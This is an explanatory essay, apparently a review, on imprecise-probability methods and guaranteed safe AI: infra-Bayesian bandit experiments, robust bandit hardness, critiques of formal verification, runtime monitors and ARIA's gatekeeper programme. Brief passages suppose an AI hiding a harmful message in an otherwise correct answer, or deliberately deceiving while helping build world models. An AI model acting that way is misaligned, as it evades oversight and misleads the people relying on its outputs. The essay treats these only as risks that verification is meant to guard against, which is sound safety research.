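This also partly answers the objection that worst-case reasoning is too cautious. An agent that planned for the worst case over everything imaginable would never act, since the resident might collapse at any moment. An infra-Bayesian agent can assign ordinary credences to its hypotheses and update them. It can learn that collapses are rare and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open.

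Credal sets turn out to be too simple for such learning. An agent that takes the worst case over a set may make a plan, observe something that the plan allowed for, and then prefer a different plan, because another member of the set has become the worst. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by attaching two extra numbers to each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the value of a reward function f as

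λ × E[f] + b

where E[f] is the expected reward under μ. A member of an ordinary credal set has λ = 1 and b = 0.

Suppose one distribution gives the corridor a 0.4 chance of being empty, in which case the robot earns a reward of 1. The robot then sees somebody there. Ordinary conditioning would discard the empty corridor. The infra-Bayesian update instead cuts the scale to 0.6 and records 0.4 × 1 as the offset. A plan with expected reward v in an occupied corridor is now worth 0.6v + 0.4, the same as before the robot looked. Every other distribution in the set keeps its own scale and offset, so the plan that was best beforehand is still best. (A final step rescales the whole set, which does not change the ranking.)

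### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, mostly two-armed bandits. When they gave it a single distribution as a check, its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

In Aryal and colleagues' first real test, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the chance of a reward before every pull. The chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It loses at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, while an agent committed to arm 1 can lose up to 0.5. But the Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that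 a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the test mainly shows that a badly chosen prior is dangerous.

In a second test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The agents don't know which arm this is or whether the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, but otherwise uses the same prior as the Bayesian agent. The reported losses imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that the 1,000 loss occurred on 1% of pulls.

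When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 4% of runs, and so did a Bayesian agent whose prior probability of a risky world was the correct 99%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 1% had one in 65% of runs. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median loss was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Each wrong pull lost 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm about 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs, and each one lost 1,000, which averages about 15 per run. Caution therefore added more loss than it prevented. It would have been worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe had been several times larger, or if nobody could have known that risky worlds were rare.

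Aryal and colleagues also tried a world that responds to the agent's policy, as residents might if they learned that the robot always stops for them. They used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave another $1 on the table. The agent found the best policy for every level of accuracy, and took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. But it had nothing to learn, because the researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

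### Which problems have fast algorithms

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, ask when a computer could learn with credal sets in a reasonable time. In a robust bandit, every hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. The learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary may choose differently every round. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is

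R = T × V − expected total reward

where V is the highest average reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis. The learner therefore competes with somebody who knows the right set but not the adversary's choices within it.

Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm assumes that the hypotheses still in play are as favourable as the data allow, then picks the arm with the highest guaranteed reward, which is the reward it would get even if the adversary did its worst. If the outcomes are worse than that, the learner has found out something new about the set. The first version has regret of order T to the power 2/3 over T rounds. The AI model GPT 6 Astra improved this to the square root of T, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.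 These results are theorems, and Kosoy and Pathak ran no experiments.

A learner with low regret can still be unsafe. An optimistic learner tries whatever might turn out well, and a regret of 1,000 could include several collisions. A household robot would have to learn this way in simulation, or behind a guardrail with its own bound on harm.

The fast algorithm also requires that the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, and that every hypothesis be a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex instead, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist. A simplex is the natural shape for probabilities over a list of possibilities, such as a resident standing still, stepping out or turning back. Most of the difficulty is in planning, since even a learner that knew the true hypothesis would struggle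 to find the arm with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

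## Whether such guarantees can be had for the real world

Suppose a verifier finds the exact worst case over a set of world models, and its collision risk is below the limit. The proof holds for every model in the set, but the real corridor the robot drives in may not match any of them. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) to answer critics who doubt that developers can close this gap. The two critiques Ammann considered most substantive are Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) and *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library.

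### A proof covers the model, not the world

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. The tool did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave roughly 80% of the risk.

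Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because developers must still convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. Imprecise probability is a way to build this deliberate vagueness into a model. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.

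This works for doubts that the modeller already has. In the earlier example, people cross the robot's path with a probability between 1% and 20%, and the slow policy hits 1% of them, so the collision risk is at most 0.2%. But suppose somebody mops the corridor, and on a wet floor the slow robot hits 10% of the people who cross. The risk can then reach 2%, four times the permitted 0.5%. Even widening the range for crossings to 0% to 100% would raise the calculated bound to only 1%, because no model in the set includes a wet floor.

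The modeller could reserve a small probability ε for the unexpected and assume the worst whenever it happens. The slow policy's bound becomes (1 − ε) × 0.2% + ε, which stays within the limit if ε is at most about 0.3%. However, the modeller can't determine from a list of known mechanisms whether 0.3% is enough for the unknown ones. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, makes a more general version of this objection. He argues that proving safety in an open world would require quantifying uncertainty perfectly, which he says is impossible.

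Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions are easier for a regulator to challenge. But different methods need different assumptions. About 600 real trips without a collision would give 95% confidence that the risk of a collision is below 0.5% per trip, if later trips resemble the tests. The testers don't have to think of wet floors, as long as the floor is wet as often in the tests as in later use. Testing becomes impractical for rare harms, since showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million trips.

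### Data about bodies, minds and adversaries

Dickson argues that the most serious threats involve systems that nobody can model or measure in enough detail. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, he says, a computer would have to simulate it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting data that nobody has. A research effort at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

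Ammann replies that this much detail is necessary only for an exact prediction. To guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, a verifier could model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. Because the test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

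A set of models helps because a bound that holds for every body doesn't require a scan of any particular one. But Dickson mentions that somebody could also cause harm by inserting the sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which a test for viral entry would miss. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, avoids the biology in a comment on Ammann's reply. He would have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, and prove only that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything else. This guarantee is much easier to obtain, but the board has to judge whether the permitted sequences are harmless.

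Guarantees are harder still to get when they depend on people. Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out over a large group, and doubts that it suits chatbots at all. Electricity grids and supply chains are better candidates. This is a problem for the household robot, because a single resident's movements do not average out, so the robot would have to be safe whatever the resident might do.

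Omissions from a world model can do more harm when an adversary is looking for them. For instance, an AI system might hide a harmful message in an otherwise correct answer. Ammann suggests proving that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information, and nobody needs to model the reader's mind. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work has solutions that a verifier could prove correct and unique.

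Hatfield-Dodds also commented on Ammann's reply. He had attended the workshop where the authors drafted the 2024 paper, but he called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous, sound over-approximations are feasible. He described the agenda as vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and several funded projects should test it.

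### Whether dangerous AI implies good models

Dalrymple and colleagues give another answer to the worry that the world is too complex to model. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume a system that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, which requires predicting the world well. They conclude that if AI can become powerful enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

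This is a good reply to the objection that chaos makes accurate models impossible in principle, since chaos would also ruin the AI's plans. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the first step with the claim in its title. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because verification requires more from a model than planning does.

The planner's model may be spread over billions of parameters in a neural network that no auditor can read. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a network with a few billion parameters far too large for formal verification tools. The model may also be too inaccurate for a safety bound. An AI whose plans work nine times in ten is dangerous, but a model that is wrong one time in ten can't support a collision limit of 0.5%. A planner can tolerate more error because it can correct its course after a surprise, whereas a verifier has to bound the harm before it approves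 the action.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable policy. This may not hold for a corridor with residents in it, because nobody has written down its rules as people did when they invented chess.

Dickson expects AI to be a major help with modelling only once it is superintelligent, when it would be too late. Ammann expects useful help sooner, from AI assistants that suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples while human experts check the result. Ammann would not automate the modelling fully, because the AI's mistakes (or deliberate deceptions) would then enter the model.

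*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of learned models. It cites research in which agents learn models with a measurable abstraction error, the error from simplifying the world. This error could be used to choose the width of a set of probability distributions, but only for the environment where it was measured. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but describes them as still challenging to construct.

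### Defining harm

A verifier could not determine from even a perfect world model which outcomes are harmful. Dickson observes that a genuine photograph can be misleading out of context, so "never spread misinformation" has no obvious formal version. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program that exchanges ordinary messages with other computers, one sequence of which happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server. To forbid this, the developer would have to specify every way the program could disrupt any other system. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour through software, data and rules face fundamental as well as practical limits.

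A set of world models does not answer this objection. If the robot wakes a resident to deliver medicine, every model may predict the same outcome while people disagree about whether it was harmful. A set of specifications, which the 2024 paper allows, would help somewhat. The developer could require the robot to satisfy every specification in the set. But if one forbids waking the resident and another forbids late medicine, there may be no policy that satisfies both. The robot could also still cause harms that none of the specifications cover.

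Ammann responds that the specification could be less ambitious, listing states that the system must not enter in one particular setting without trying to capture everything people value. AI tools could look for gaps in a draft by generating surprising consequences of it. Ammann adds that most safety methods face a mismatch between what people intend and what they specify, and that a written specification can at least be inspected. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

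*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) announces an impossibility theorem for systems that check AI agents. An older argument of this kind was based on the halting problem (no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop). Omohundro had already replied to it that developers don't need to verify every program, because they can design their own to be verifiable. This is a good answer for the developer's own software, since it is acceptable for a checker to reject some safe programs. It doesn't help with the database bug, because the developer did not design the other server.

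### How model errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what a proof is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose that a policy provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. In the real world, the policy then satisfies the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The model makes no error in the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and each later step multiplies this lower bound by 1 − ε.

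| Chance of a model error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If a model is wrong once in 1,000 steps, it guarantees safety over 1,000 steps with a probability of only about 37%. The real probability of safety may be much higher, because many model errors are harmless. To guarantee 99% over the same period, the model must be wrong only about once in 100,000 steps.

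A wider set of distributions lowers ε, because a model that makes less specific predictions is wrong less often. Imprecise probability can therefore strengthen a guarantee about the real world, but a wider set also leads the verifier to approve fewer policies.

A developer still has to find out what ε is. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that ε is below 0.00001, the developer would need about 300,000 steps without an error, in conditions that match later use. A guarantee that takes ε from tests therefore also depends on the test conditions matching later use.

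The formula also assumes that the limit on errors holds at every step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. A missing mechanism may violate this assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model omits something that will eventually cause harm. Over a long enough deployment, the probability of safety can't exceed 95%, even if the model makes no other errors.

### Short deployments, monitors and backup systems

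One response is to approve the system for only a short time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Short plans are easier to verify, and with an error rate of 0.001 per step, the guarantee over ten steps is 99%. But over 100 deployments of ten steps, it falls to 37%, the same as for one deployment of 1,000 steps. A short horizon therefore reduces the total risk only if the model is corrected between deployments.

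A runtime monitor continuously checks for errors by comparing sensor readings with what the world model allows, and disables the main system if they disagree. Since a self-driving car can't safely switch off its controller at speed, Dalrymple and colleagues also require a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller and a more cautious baseline controller. The verifier checks that the baseline controller could still recover the system over a short horizon of at least two steps, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. If two more steps under the advanced controller would take the system beyond recovery, the baseline controller takes over at the next step. The household robot could drive fast as long as its slow policy could still stop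 it in time.

Suppose the model is wrong at one step in 1,000, but the monitor and backup contain 99 of every 100 errors. Uncontained errors then occur at one step in 100,000, and the 1,000-step guarantee goes back up to 99%. But the figure of 99 in 100 is another claim about the world, and it depends on having time to react. There is time if a temperature is rising slowly, but not if the error has already released a pathogen.

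Wide sets also make errors harder to detect. If the model allows any crossing probability from 1% to 20%, no single trip can contradict it, because both a crossing and an empty corridor are possible. If the real probability were 40%, the monitor would probably need a few dozen trips to detect the error. No observation can contradict a model that allows everything, so its monitor would never sound an alarm.

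Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. It would still be useful, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring is meant to detect signs that the model is wrong. His objection to the name "guaranteed safe AI" is stronger. One commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and said that "guaranteed" would be a misnomer in that case.

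### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple's ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI, was meant to demonstrate such guarantees in practice. Its original thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep an autonomous agent within verified limits. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped success would create a scientific consensus and make it rational for rival developers to use superhuman AI only with quantitative safety guarantees.

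The programme's budget is £59 million. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one led by Staton and one led by Kosoy. It asked the teams to define languages for world models that can represent different sources of uncertainty and soundly over-approximate real systems. ARIA names imprecise probability among the group's areas of expertise.

ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a machine-learning team to develop the AI that would use these languages, but it cancelled this part in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without the programme's help. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable to him than when the programme began, and he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would not select one. ARIA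 moved the money to its modelling and verification tools.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. By then Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser. ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

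ARIA cancelled the larger physical demonstrations before they started, and none of the stated reasons for the change of course was a failed attempt to build a sound world model. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether the demonstrations would have worked, but it means that the programme has not produced the test that Hatfield-Dodds's critics told him to wait for.

Cybersecurity is also the area where the sceptics' objections are weakest, because a model of a program can match the program very closely. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dickson already accepts that verification works well for software, so more successes there would not answer his doubts about whether it can work for bodies and societies.

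The revised thesis still aims for a framework that covers both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and it includes the step from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models among the advances it aims for. It also still lists robots in human environments as a possible application. For scientific models of the climate or epidemics, however, it suggests that verification may have to target consistency instead of correctness, though a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

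### The falling cost of proofs

Dalrymple et al. (2024) wrote that strong guarantees were very burdensome to obtain, even for relatively simple properties of software, because they required specialised human labour. This obstacle has shrunk quickly. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write the code as well as the proof, they succeeded in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

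AI systems have also become better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Ammann reported in 2025 that the success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Ammann's revised thesis cites a later paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al. 2025). Nobody has to trust an AI that writes a formal proof, because a separate program checks the proof and that program can be small. Tegmark puts one such checker at 300 lines of code.

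Easier proofs are useful for imprecise models, since larger sets are usually harder to verify. The hardness results for sets still apply, so some problems will remain out of reach however good the AI is. But the main difficulty is now in the inputs to the proof. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proofs than with modelling and specification. The revised ARIA thesis also predicts that trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and ARIA is funding work to help people audit them.

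This is a small problem for a mathematical conjecture, because experts can read the statement and agree on what it means. For the household robot, a checker can confirm that a collision risk of at most 0.2% follows from a crossing probability of at most 20%, but someone still has to find out how often residents cross the corridor and account for the possibility that the floor is wet.
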